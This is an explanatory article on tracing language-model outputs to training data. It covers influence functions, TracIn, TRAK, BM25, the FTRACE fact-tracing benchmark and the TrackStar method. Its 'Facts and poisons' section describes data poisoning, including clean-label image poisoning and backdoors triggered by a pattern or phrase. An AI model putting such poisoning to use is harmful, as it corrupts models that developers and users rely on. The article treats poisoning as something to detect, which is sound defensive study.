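# Tracing facts and poisoned examples back to a model's training data

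## What does it mean to trace a model's output to its training data?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output of a machine-learning model. Such a model, whether it labels photographs or continues text, is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training computes a loss for each example, a number that is high when the model's output fits the example badly, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The finished model contains no record of which example moved which parameter, so attribution methods try to reconstruct one.

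The idea dates to at least the 1970s, when statisticians studied how much a single unusual data point could change a fitted line. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the statisticians' main tool, the influence function, to neural networks. The output being traced, such as a prompt with its answer or a misclassified image, is called the query. Researchers have used attribution to find where a language model learned a fact and to find examples that an attacker planted in the training data.

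### The ideal question and its price

Koh and Liang start by asking how a model's prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training set. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, train again from scratch and compare the two models' predictions. Statisticians call this leave-one-out retraining, and ranking all n examples this way takes n further training runs.

Retraining a small image classifier without each example in turn is tedious but possible. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained a small network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 labelled training photographs, in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, 50,000 leave-one-out runs would take well over a week. The same approach is impractical for a large language model, because training it once costs millions of dollars and its training text contains a vast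 number of passages. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, also cite a proof that determining one example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known.

The exact leave-one-out answer can also mislead. Suppose a fact appears on forty web pages in nearly the same words. If any one page is deleted, the model still learns the fact from the other thirty-nine, so every page gets a score near zero even though the model learned the fact from them. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to the leave-one-out question itself in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that the effect of a group of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their individual effects. Training also involves random choices,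 so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently, and part of the difference between models trained with and without an example may have nothing to do with that example.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang's substitute for retraining gives the example slightly more weight instead of deleting it. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the n examples. Add to that average an extra term $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, where z is the training example and $\epsilon$ a tiny number, and the minimum moves a little. The influence of z on a query $z_q$ is the rate at which the query's loss changes as $\epsilon$ grows from zero:

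$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_q) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right belongs to the training example and gives the direction and strength of its push on the parameters. The gradient on the left gives the sensitivity of the query's loss to each parameter. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse converts the push into a change in the parameters. The same push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss curves little, because they can move there without greatly worsening the fit to the other examples. Where the loss curves steeply, they move less because of what Koh and Liang call the other training points' "resistance".

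For example, the least-squares fit of a single number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 is their mean, 4. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the last point is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1. Deleting a point changes its weight by −1/n, here −1/4, so the formula predicts that the fit moves by −6/4, to 2.5. Refitting without the point gives 2. With thousands of points, the gap would be negligible.

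The sign of an influence score can be confusing because papers use different conventions. In the formula above, a negative value marks a helpful example, since giving that example more weight lowers the query's loss (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). Many papers flip the sign so that high scores mean support. For language models, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces the query's loss with the log-probability of the completion given its prompt, so helpful passages get positive scores.

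Most of the computation comes from H. Forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for n training examples and p parameters, and for a model with a billion parameters H has $10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building H by approximating the product of its inverse and the query's gradient through repeated steps that each take little computation. They do this once per query, and then need only one dot product for each training example. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their predictions closely matched the changes they measured after retraining the model.

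The formula is harder to apply to deep networks because it assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Large models have no unique lowest point and usually stop training before reaching any. Grosse and colleagues report that influence functions for neural networks poorly approximate the effect of retraining, which they were meant to estimate. On the account they adopt, the formula approximates a more local experiment: adjust the finished model to fit the extra example somewhat better, while penalising changes to its other predictions or its parameters. A high score therefore means that slightly adjusting the finished model to fit the passage better would make the answer more probable. Concluding that the model originally learned the answer from that passage requires a further inference.

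Grosse and colleagues scaled the calculation to models of up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the curvature along each of the resulting directions. The small matrices are easy to invert, and the same fit can be reused for every query. They applied EK-FAC to the multilayer-perceptron layers only, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and not to the attention layers.

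That removes one bottleneck, but the method still has to compute a gradient for every candidate passage. For a whole pretraining corpus, this takes about as much compute as pretraining did, and a naive search would repeat it for each query. Grosse and colleagues either kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most telling words with the query, or compressed the gradients of many queries and ran them together over a sample of the corpus. The word filter discards passages that are related in substance but share few words with the query. Hardware and software have since improved. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scaled several attribution methods to a model of 110 billion parameters on four processors, though each run in that speed test scored only 512 training sequences.

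### Other ways to score an example

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, drops the Hessian and follows the training run. In its ideal form it adds up, over every step that used example z, the fall in the query's loss at that step. Summed over all examples, these amounts equal the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Nobody can replay a long run for each new query, so the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

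$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z_q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the i-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ the step size at that time. When the two gradients point the same way, a step on z also reduces the loss on the query. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Near-copies do not cancel each other's scores here, since each one is credited with the loss reduction from its own steps. However, the scores depend on which checkpoints are kept, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only a selection of them may reduce accuracy. Late checkpoints are particularly poor because the gradients of examples shrink once the model has learned them, an effect called saturation. In a test on handwritten digits, one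 checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did. With a single checkpoint and no step size, TracIn reduces to plain gradient similarity.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed datamodels, which return to retraining as a way to measure attribution. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded how confidently each one classified a given test photograph. Then they fitted a linear formula that predicts this confidence from which training photographs were present. The fitted weight of a photograph is its attribution score. Predictions for new random subsets correlated with the real outcomes at above 0.99, which is remarkable for a formula that only adds up contributions. Datamodels describe what a training procedure tends to produce from the data, averaged over many runs, rather than the quirks of one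 model. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) treat datamodels as accurate but say they require far too much computation for large models.

TRAK is designed to reach the same accuracy with only a handful of models. Park and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, so that each example's gradient serves as its input features. They multiply these gradients by a random matrix, which makes them much shorter while nearly preserving the dot products between them. The simplified model is a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out formula. They then average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and set small scores to zero. On their own measure of accuracy, TRAK came close to datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

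Embedding similarity needs no gradients. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input, and inputs that the network processes similarly have embeddings close together. The method ranks training examples by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The results often look convincing, but Park and colleagues found that such scores could not usefully predict how outputs change when the training set changes. Koh and Liang give an example of what raw resemblance misses, using pixels rather than embeddings. In a classifier that separated 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a 7, because they looked so different from the test image.

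BM25 makes no use of the model at all. It is a standard formula from search engines, which scores a text by the words it shares with the query and weights each word by its rarity. In the simplified variant of Grosse and colleagues a text's score is the sum, over the shared words, of

$$\log\left(\frac{C-c+0.5}{c+0.5}+1\right)$$

where C is the number of texts in the corpus and c the number that contain the word. Among a million texts, a word that occurs in ten of them counts for 11.5 and a word that occurs in half of them for 0.7. (The full formula also adjusts for repeated words and for the length of the text.) A shared surname thus outweighs a dozen shared commonplaces. BM25 cannot detect influence except by coincidence, which makes it an awkward rival when it wins.

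### Why the length of a gradient matters

The dot product of two gradients grows with their lengths and with how closely their directions match. For example, in a model with two parameters, a query might have the gradient (1, 0). A relevant training example has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), which points in almost the same direction. A long, irrelevant example has the gradient (5, 12), which points mostly in another direction.

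| Training example | Gradient | Length of gradient | Dot product with query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Long, irrelevant | (5, 12) | 13 | 5 | 0.38 |

The raw dot product ranks the irrelevant example first, with a score of 5 against 0.9 for the relevant one. Cosine similarity divides the product by the lengths of both gradients, so only direction counts and the order reverses. An inverse Hessian would not correct the raw product's ranking here unless it mixed the two parameters, because otherwise it would multiply both products by the same factor.

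The numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier finding that some outlying examples have very large gradients and that dot products overestimate their influence. In a language model, a passage's gradient is a sum with one term for each token (a word or piece of a word), so long texts can also have large gradients. Passages with large gradients rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

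Dividing by length has its own drawback, because it ignores that an example with a large gradient did move the parameters further when training reached it. Koh and Liang consider it a merit of influence functions that they give more weight to examples the model fits badly, since outliers can dominate a model. So someone looking for the text that bears on this answer in particular has reason to use the cosine, while the product suits someone who wants the total effect on the model.

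### Facts and poisons

Fact tracing means trying to identify the training examples that taught a language model a factual claim. A fact-tracing method takes a prompt and its answer as the query and ranks training passages. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on this task using a small language model and FTRACE-TREX, the first fact-tracing benchmark.

Tracing a model's output to its training data can mean finding a stating passage or an influential example, which everyday speech doesn't distinguish. A stating passage is a training text that states the fact, whether or not the model learned it there. An influential example is one whose presence changes how likely the model is to give the output. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", Grosse and colleagues show a highly influential passage about Thanksgiving proclamations. It mentions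 President George Washington and, a little later, America's first Thanksgiving Proclamation, but doesn't state that he was the first president. A reader who wants a citation for the claim would reject this passage, though it may be what someone explaining the model's behaviour needs.

The other use concerns data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers who gather text and images from the open web are exposed to this because anyone can publish a page that a crawler may collect. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classifies the attacks by the attacker's goals and what they control.

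The crudest poisoning attacks aim to reduce a model's overall accuracy. For example, an attacker can send spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. After the spam filter SpamBayes learns from those messages, it starts to reject legitimate mail. A targeted attack changes the output for a chosen input without reducing general accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues mention one that makes a speech recognition system misidentify a particular digit when a particular person says it. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because the usual accuracy tests don't detect them.

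Clean-label poisoning, which can serve either aim, uses poisoned examples whose labels look correct to a human. In one version, the attacker imperceptibly alters the pixels of a dog photograph until the network's internal features for it nearly match those of a target photograph of a cat. The label "dog" still looks right. After training on several such images, the network tends to classify the region of feature space around the target as dog, and so misclassifies the target. People can't detect this poison by looking at the images. Attribution is better suited to the task because it examines each example's effect on the model, although the same gradient calculations can help an attacker design the poison.

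A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. The attacker plants it by tampering with the training data, then activates it after deployment by putting the trigger in an input. Backdoors are hard to trace because attribution starts from a query, here an example of the misbehaviour, and there is no such example until someone comes across the trigger.

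### What counts as a correct trace

The simplest way to check an attribution method is to see whether its top-ranked examples make sense. Park and colleagues reject this check as subjective and unreliable. A method that doesn't measure influence could also pick examples that resemble the output. Published tests use three stricter standards, and a method can pass one and fail another.

By one standard, a trace is correct if the training example states the fact. Annotators or a program label the passages that contain it, and the same labels can be used to test every method and model, so testing takes little work. However, any method that is good at finding text about the query's subject will also score well, including a search engine that doesn't use the model at all.

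Another standard counts a trace as correct if it leads to an example the tester planted. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by how much each influenced its own loss, expecting the mislabelled ones to rank high. Their method, TracIn, placed more than 80% of them in the first fifth of the ranking, where the rival methods found fewer than half. In a poisoning test, the planted examples are the poisoned ones. The tester knows which examples were planted but only assumes that they caused the error. Some may have no effect, and unplanted examples may contribute to the same error.

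Under the remaining standard, which is the closest to the ideal question, a trace is correct if removing the example, or more often a group of examples, changes the output. Checking this requires retraining the model, so it is practical only for small models or small training sets, and it has the same problems with copies and random variation. The other two standards don't establish cause, so a method that does well only on them has been shown to find relevant or suspicious data, but not necessarily the data that caused the output.

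When the correct sources are labelled or planted, papers use measures from information retrieval. They also call these sources proponents, a looser use of the word than Pruthi and colleagues', because the label comes from the benchmark rather than a score. Precision is the share of returned examples that are correct. Recall@k is the share of all correct sources that appear in the top k results, but some papers use the name for the share of queries with at least one correct source in the top k. If four passages state a fact and two of them reach the top ten, recall@10 for that query is 0.5 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

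Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first correct source for each query. It is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by that rank. If the first correct source comes at ranks 1, 2 and 4 for three queries, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Moving the first correct source from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's score by 0.5, as much as moving it from rank 2 to outside the ranking entirely.

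All such figures depend on how many texts are searched. A case study in *Usable XAI* (2024) measured how often EK-FAC influence ranked the right training text among the top K, in pools of one right text and 99 wrong ones. A random guess would rank the right text first 1% of the time, and finding it in a corpus of a billion passages would be much harder.

When a large training set contains only a few poisoned examples, a method that catches more of them usually flags more clean ones too, so precision falls as recall rises. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned. A method that flags 20 examples and catches 8 of the poisoned ones has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8. Flagging 200 might catch all 10, but precision would fall to 0.05. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off across all cut-offs. To compute it, one moves the cut-off down the method's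 ranking of examples, plots precision against recall at each point, and takes the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the share of poison in the data, which is 0.001 here, so a score of 0.3 may be a considerable achievement even though it looks poor.

The removal test applies the causal standard by deleting the top-ranked examples, retraining the model, and measuring how much the output changes. The result means little without a comparison run that deletes the same number of examples at random. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to choose which images to delete. They found that for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, deleting fewer than 200 chosen training images, 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make the model misclassify the test image.

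Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score extends the check to arbitrary changes in the data. They draw 100 random halves of the training set, train models on each, and compare the models' actual outputs with predictions made by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each half. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if its attribution scores carry no information. Because it tests attribution scores over the whole training set, a high value does not guarantee that the few highest-ranked examples are the right ones.

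## How was fact tracing first tested, and why did word matching win?

No one can say for certain which sentences in a pretraining corpus taught a language model that Mishal Husain works for the BBC, so fact tracing began without known answers to test against. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) created some. They found facts that a pretrained model got wrong, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a smaller dataset of sentences stating those facts. If the model then got a fact right, they counted the sentences stating it as its true sources. They called this method novel fact injection and used it to build a benchmark named FTRACE.

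The recipe assumes that the model had no other way to learn the fact, and Akyürek and colleagues point out two ways this assumption can fail. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 10% before fine-tuning arguably knows something already. A model can also infer one fact from another. If it reads that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, it may conclude that he was born in Hawaii, but the answer key lists only sentences that mention Hawaii. The answer key therefore identifies passages that state the fact, and the recipe has to assume that these are also the passages that influenced the model.

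### Real facts and invented ones

The set of real facts, FTRACE-TREX, was built from TREx, a collection of encyclopedia sentences annotated with the facts in each sentence and the positions of each fact's subject and object. For every fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues blanked out either the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap. This gave them 1,560,453 training examples covering about 550,000 facts. For queries they used LAMA, an existing test of what language models know, which puts each fact into a template such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". They matched 31,479 LAMA queries to TREx. The average query has 83 correct examples, but many are the same sentence with a different gap, so the benchmark scores whole sentences and gives each one the highest score of any of its versions.

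A second set, FTRACE-SYNTH, consists of invented facts about 5,000 entities that have numbers for names. Each name is spelled four ways, so entity 4 appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". Akyürek and colleagues linked random pairs of entities through 37 relations from TREx and gave each relation two phrasings. The resulting facts are nonsense ("entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII"), but they cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and no other fact implies them. This set has 3.19 million training examples, each stating two facts, and 10,000 queries.

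### The candidate lists

Scoring every training example for every query would have taken far too long. TracIn needed about 15 minutes on a set of graphics processors to score a few hundred examples for one query, and at that rate the full set of real facts would take around six weeks per query. Compressing the gradients would have been faster, but then a poor result might have been the fault of the compression. Akyürek and colleagues instead gave each method a short list of candidates for each query. The list contained:

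- all the labelled sources
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest in the whole training set
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples of any kind

They added examples with the same answer because they had noticed that attribution methods tend to retrieve such examples even when the subject is wrong.

These lists inflate the scores of every method except BM25. Suppose TracIn ranks a correct sentence second on its list, for a reciprocal rank of 0.5. If 50 of the sentences left off the list would have scored higher, the correct sentence would rank 52nd in the full set, and its reciprocal rank would be about 0.02. BM25's score isn't inflated because its strongest distractors from the whole training set are already on the list. A method that loses to BM25 on the list would therefore also lose on the full set, but one that beats BM25 on the list might still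 lose to it on the full set.

### BM25 comes out ahead

The model was mT5-base, a language model with 580 million parameters that reads an input text and writes an output text. Akyürek and colleagues judged influence functions too expensive for it, so TracIn represented the gradient methods, with each gradient scaled to the same length. Its rival among the methods that consult the model was embedding similarity. They tested only on queries where the right answer was missing from the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and came first afterwards, and they averaged the results over three random samples of 200 such queries. (For the invented facts there were two samples.)

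The table gives their results on a scale from 0 to 100. The same-answer baseline gives an equal score to every example with the query's answer, to check whether the other methods do more than match answers.

| Method | Checkpoints | Real facts, MRR | Real facts, recall@10 | Invented facts, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-answer baseline | none | 14.5 | 10.3 | 36.5 |
| BM25 | none | 77.6 | 60.9 | 87.7 |
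| TracIn | fine-tuning | 48.6 | 56.0 | 100 |
| TracIn | pretraining | 62.4 | 57.5 | – |
| Embeddings | fine-tuning | 64.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 |
| Embeddings | pretraining | 60.6 | 54.9 | – |
| TracIn + embeddings | fine-tuning | 58.5 | 61.7 | 100 |
| TracIn + embeddings | pretraining | 67.7 | 61.6 | – |

On real facts, BM25 reached an MRR of 77.6, while the best rival, which added the TracIn and embedding scores together, reached 67.7. Akyürek and colleagues ran BM25 with its default settings but tried many versions of the other methods and reported the best, so poor tuning of those methods is unlikely to explain the gap. On recall@10, the combined method scored slightly higher than BM25, by less than the margin of error. BM25 was therefore better at ranking a correct sentence at or near the top, but not at getting more of the correct sentences into the first ten results.

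The labelling method largely explains why BM25 did better. TREx marks where a fact's subject and object appear in a sentence, so a labelled sentence refers to both. BM25 searches with the gap in the query filled in, so it looks for "Kenneth Leighton", "plays" and "piano" together, which is almost the same as the labelling rule. For this query, BM25's top three results were all versions of one sentence, which says that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a prize-winning fantasia for piano. The benchmark counts them as correct, although the sentence doesn't say that he played the piano. TracIn returned a Quaker school called Leighton Park, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road.

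The order reversed on the invented facts, where TracIn reached a perfect MRR of 100 and BM25 reached 87.7. BM25 splits texts at spaces, so it treats "entity-2686", "2686-entity" and "MMDCLXXXVI-entity" as three unrelated words. Its MRR was still higher than on real facts, because each query has dozens of correct sources and only one has to share the query's spelling for a high MRR. The difference is clearer in the first ten results, of which 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25.

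This result provides only limited support for gradient methods. TracIn's score of 100 is an upper bound from a short list. Such a bound was enough to show that BM25 beat TracIn on real facts, but it can't show that TracIn beat BM25 here. Embedding similarity also scored 99.6 without using gradients. The invented set has less shared wording than the real one and contains nothing the model could have known beforehand, so comparing the two sets can't separate the effects of these differences.

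### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that much of TracIn's problem came from what the model had learned before fine-tuning. mT5's pretraining text included all of Wikipedia, so most of the facts in FTRACE-TREX had already appeared there in some form. Before fine-tuning, the right answer was among mT5's top three predictions for 24.3% of the queries.

Facts that a model has already learned cause saturation, the same fading of gradients that weakens TracIn's late checkpoints. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss is −log p, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the token's raw score is −(1 − p). The size of this derivative falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, and the rest of the gradient shrinks with it. A training sentence that the model can already complete therefore hardly moves the parameters during fine-tuning, so TracIn has almost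 nothing to measure. Rescaling the gradient to a standard length doesn't restore the lost information, because the remaining gradient's direction may have little to do with how the model learned the fact.

This is why they tested only on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning. The filter is imperfect because the right answer can rank just below the model's top guesses, so that a small change to the model is enough to raise it. Influence may also be spread over many similar pretraining sentences, so that no single one stands out.

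One result fits the saturation account well. On facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, TracIn did better with checkpoints from early pretraining (62.4) than with checkpoints from fine-tuning (48.6). The early checkpoints came before the model learned the answers, so their gradients had not yet faded. But they also came before the training steps that TracIn is supposed to add up, so it is odd to read the scores as a record of how fine-tuning taught the model the fact.

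A result in the paper's appendix fits the saturation explanation less well. Akyürek and colleagues also tested facts that the model had learned during pretraining. If saturation were the full explanation, the fine-tuning checkpoints should have done badly on these facts, because the model knew them before fine-tuning began. Instead, they scored 64.2, against 54.5 for the pretraining checkpoints. Akyürek and colleagues warn against direct comparison, because facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many labelled sources on average. This caution is fair, but it leaves the evidence for saturation on real facts weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

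### Settings that changed the result

TracIn's score depended heavily on choices its formula doesn't specify. Not scaling the gradients to equal length lowered its MRR by 32.9 points with pretraining checkpoints, but by only 3.4 points with fine-tuning checkpoints, which is within the margin of error.

Akyürek and colleagues also corrected for the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. TracIn's formula assumes that each training step follows the raw gradient. But mT5's optimiser, Adafactor, rescales each parameter's gradient according to the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter whose gradients are usually large moves less than it would under the raw gradient. Applying the same rescaling in TracIn makes its scores match the actual training steps more closely. Without this correction, MRR was 7.2 points lower with pretraining checkpoints, and recall@10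 was 11.3 points lower with fine-tuning checkpoints.

TracIn's results also depended on whether the measured loss included the marker at the end of the answer. Including it lowered MRR by 24.8 points with pretraining checkpoints but raised it by 5.5 with fine-tuning checkpoints. The researchers attribute the drop to mT5's pretraining, which taught the model to fill several gaps in one output, so it assigned low probability to the text ending after one answer.

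TracIn did best when it used gradients from the embedding layer alone, the model's first layer, which is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This surprised Akyürek and colleagues, because most earlier work had used the last layer. The table has one row per token, and an example affects only the rows for tokens it contains, so two examples with no token in common would get a score of exactly zero. With this layer, TracIn was therefore also matching words, though it weighted each shared token by how much the model's error depended on it. That probably explains why, for the query about Mishal Husain, it ranked sentences about a physicist and a Malaysian man with the same surname second and third. Embedding similarity also worked best at this layer, and Akyürek and colleagues concluded that much of its success came from similar vocabulary.

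Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 that early layers generally give better influence scores, because gradients in other layers tend to cancel. If one example pushes a parameter by +5 and another by −4, the parameter moves by only 1, but both examples look influential. The cancellation ratio, which is the total push divided by the net movement, is 9 here; a ratio of 1 would mean no cancellation. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this argument on four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They corrupted some labels in eight standard language tasks, used influence scores to choose 30% of the training examples for removal, and retrained. The embedding layer had the lowest cancellation ratio, but the ratio correlated only weakly (between −0.3 and 0.3) with how much a layer's scores helped.

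In Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results, and the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15%. In the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large, TracIn still did best on the embedding layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, no layer or method beat removing examples at random. The ranking also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. When they replaced averaging with a voting scheme, TracIn on Mistral's final classification layer rose from twelfth place to joint first.

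This doesn't directly overturn the FTRACE result, because finding wrong labels is a different task from finding sentences about a named person. Shared names are a strong clue in fact tracing but probably a weak one in finding wrong labels. The embedding layer may therefore have succeeded on FTRACE-TREX more because shared names help on that benchmark than because influence generally shows up in that layer.

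### TRAK's removal test

In 2023, Park and colleagues ran TRAK on FTRACE-TREX with the same kind of candidate lists. They used mT5-small, which has about 300 million parameters, because the larger model required too much computation. TRAK reached an MRR of 0.42, much better than TracIn's 0.09 but still far below the 0.77 for BM25 word matching (42, 9 and 77 on the scale of the table above).

TracIn's score is far below what Akyürek and colleagues found. Park and colleagues say the exact numbers are not comparable because the models differ. But model size may not be the only reason for the gap, since a single change of settings lowered TracIn's score by up to 33 points in the earlier study. TRAK's lead over TracIn here is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

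Park and colleagues then questioned the answer key itself. If the labelled sentences really taught the model its facts, deleting them should make it fail. They chose 50 facts that mT5-small got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and prepared three reduced training sets:

| Examples deleted | Number deleted | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
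| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled sources | 10,780 | 12% |

Park and colleagues fine-tuned the original pretrained model again on each reduced training set and averaged the results over eight models. After every labelled source was removed, the models still answered about 88% of the questions correctly. Removing TRAK's picks, which had scored poorly against the labels, lowered accuracy by nearly three times as much. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low score is an artifact of the benchmark, which rewards finding passages that state a fact rather than examples that influence the model.

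The comparison between TRAK and BM25 is the most convincing part, since each method deleted about 1.2% of the training set. The labelled sources were a smaller group, so some of the difference between 12% and 34% could come from the number of examples deleted. The test also used only fifty facts. If each fact counts as one yes-or-no result, the margin of error is about 13 points either way on the 34% and about 9 points on the 12%, though averaging over eight models narrows this somewhat. TRAK and BM25 are probably ranked correctly, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

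The starting accuracy of 100% is also a problem, because Park and colleagues chose 50 facts that a fine-tuned model had already answered correctly. A second model fine-tuned on the same complete data might miss a few of them by chance. None of the three deletions was random, which could have helped to measure this loss. The loss may account for an equal part of each of the 10%, 12% and 34% drops. If so, the labelled sources mattered even less than the experiment suggests.

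### Why the models could still answer

Park and colleagues offer three explanations, and the simplest is that the labels contain errors. TREx's annotation is partly automatic, and if it missed sentences that state a fact, the model could still learn the fact from those. The researchers doubt that this is the sole cause, because deleting the sentences TRAK picked did much more damage than deleting the labelled sources. BM25's result supports their doubt. An unlabelled sentence that states the fact would usually contain the same names, so BM25 should find many such sentences, but deleting its picks did no more harm than deleting the labelled sources.

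The model may also combine facts. One sentence might say that the largest pyramid is in Giza and another that Giza is a city in Egypt. Neither states which country has the largest pyramid, so neither is labeled as a source for that fact, but a model that learns both could infer it. The labels would then miss the sentences that led to the model's answer. Akyürek and colleagues had raised the same possibility, using Honolulu and Hawaii as the example.

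A model may also learn a pattern from the form of sentences. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to call a person from Korea "Korean" after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Here the influential training example doesn't mention the subject of the query, so a search for names wouldn't find it.

Another explanation is that mT5 may have partly learned the facts in pretraining, since its pretraining data included Wikipedia. Akyürek and colleagues remark that a model can be close to producing an answer before fine-tuning. Park and colleagues counted a fact as new if the pretrained model generated the wrong answer, but a model can do that while ranking the right answer second. Fine-tuning might then mostly teach the model how to respond to fill-in-the-gap questions and bring out facts it had partly learned. If so, deleting the sentences that state a fact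 would do little harm, while deleting sentences that teach the format or the type of answer could do a lot.

The removal test doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it deletes the examples TRAK picked for all 50 facts together and measures accuracy only on those 50 facts. Also measuring accuracy on other facts of the same class would have separated the two cases. That accuracy should fall if TRAK had found sentences that teach the model how to answer a whole class of questions, but hardly change if it had found the particular sentences behind each answer. Another way to separate them would have been to delete only the examples TRAK picked for one fact and check whether the model still got that fact right.

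The test does show that, for most of these 50 facts in this small model, the labelled sentences were not necessary for the answer. This undermines FTRACE-TREX as a measure of causal influence, though it can still measure how well a method finds text about a fact. The test doesn't show how TRAK would perform in other settings, but later experiments with a method called TrackStar found that TRAK fails when it has to search a large candidate set. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) has since rerun the removal test on 50 facts with deletions of several sizes.

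## Can a fact be traced through an entire pretraining corpus?

The first fact-tracing tests covered facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, and each method ranked only a few hundred candidate sentences per fact. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, from far more text. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a model with 8 billion parameters on English C4, a cleaned collection of web pages with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then ranked every passage in C4 for each of 5,415 facts.

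The paper's method, TrackStar (written Trac\*, after TracIn and TRAK), is a form of gradient similarity. Most of its parts come from earlier methods. The main addition is a correction that discounts what the queries have in common.

### From gradient to score

TrackStar converts each passage and each query to a list of 65,536 numbers, then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

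$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z,z_q)=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}$$

The calculation starts from the loss gradient. The loss covers every token of a passage, but only the answer tokens of a query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". The gradient includes all the model's parameters except the embedding table, the layer where TracIn had done best in the earlier test with mT5.

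The next step divides each entry of the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of that parameter's gradient. This Adafactor correction, which had already improved TracIn's scores, keeps parameters that have large gradients for almost any text from dominating the comparison. The division must come before compression because compression mixes the parameters together.

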